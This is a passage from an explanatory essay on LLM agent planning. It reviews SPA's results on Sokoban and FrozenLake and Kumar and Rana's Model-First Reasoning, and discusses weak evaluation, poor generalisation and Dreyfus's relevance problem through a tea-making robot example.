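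Pass@8 measures exploration only indirectly, so the researchers also counted the positions that the agents visited. In Sokoban, SPA's agents visited fewer positions than the ordinary agents (25 compared with 40), but 48% of theirs lay on a successful path, compared with 12.5% for the ordinary agents.

All these figures come from single training runs, and none of the trained models had more than three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). A larger concern is that people, not the models, decided that the player, boxes and targets were relevant, and the game's software supplied the true state of the board. A household robot has no such software to correct it, and nobody can list in advance the coordinates that will matter in a situation such as a flooded kitchen.

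Learning one game also did not help the model with another. After SPA training on Sokoban, it solved 15.9% of FrozenLake problems, slightly fewer than the 17.2% it had solved with no training. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a generalisable framework, which works in many settings if it gets training data from each, from a generalisable agent, which can handle settings absent from its training data. SPA may be a generalisable framework, but these results give little sign that it produces generalisable agents.

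### Writing a model of the problem first

Model-First Reasoning needs no training or exploration. In *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents*, Kumar and Rana (2025) first prompt a language model to list the "relevant entities" in a problem, the properties that can change, the possible actions with their conditions and effects, and the constraints, without proposing a solution yet. They then prompt it for a plan that uses only what is on the list. For making tea, the list might include the cup, the kettle and the water level, a boiling action that requires a full kettle, and a rule against waking the child.

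ProRAC's prompts supplied descriptions of actions, whereas here the model has to write its own. The written list is meant to stop the model from forgetting a constraint or inventing an action halfway through a plan. A person can also read the list and correct it.

The evidence that this works is weak. Kumar and Rana gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude tasks such as scheduling medication and planning routes, and compared their method with two common ways of prompting a model to reason. They rated selected examples themselves, knowing which method was theirs. For broken constraints, they rated their method "Low" and the others "Medium" and "Medium-Low". One of their three criteria was how clearly the plan was structured, which favours a method that prompts for structure. The paper does not give the number of examples or the model versions. The abstract mentions experiments that isolate the effect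 of separating the two steps, but the paper reports no results from them.

The first prompt raises Dreyfus's worry about relevance, because a model has to recognise which entities are relevant before it can list them. It does not bring back his regress of rules, because the learned network produces the list without looking up a rule. But the list can be no better than the network's ability to recognise what matters.

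The second prompt could make a bad judgement worse. Suppose the tea robot leaves the plumbing off its list, as almost anyone would, and then water starts to come through the ceiling. An agent without a list might take the water into account, but this one has instructions to plan only with cups, kettles and tea. Kumar and Rana acknowledge that a mistake in the list directly affects the plan.

An agent could revise its list as it goes, as Astra did with its notes on the games, but it would need some way to tell that the list was incomplete. A failed prediction can reveal an error in an entry, for example when the kettle should be hot but is still cold. Omissions are harder to detect this way. If the list doesn't mention the floor, it contains no prediction that a puddle could contradict. The robot would have to notice the puddle without relying on the list, and judge that it was important enough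 to add.
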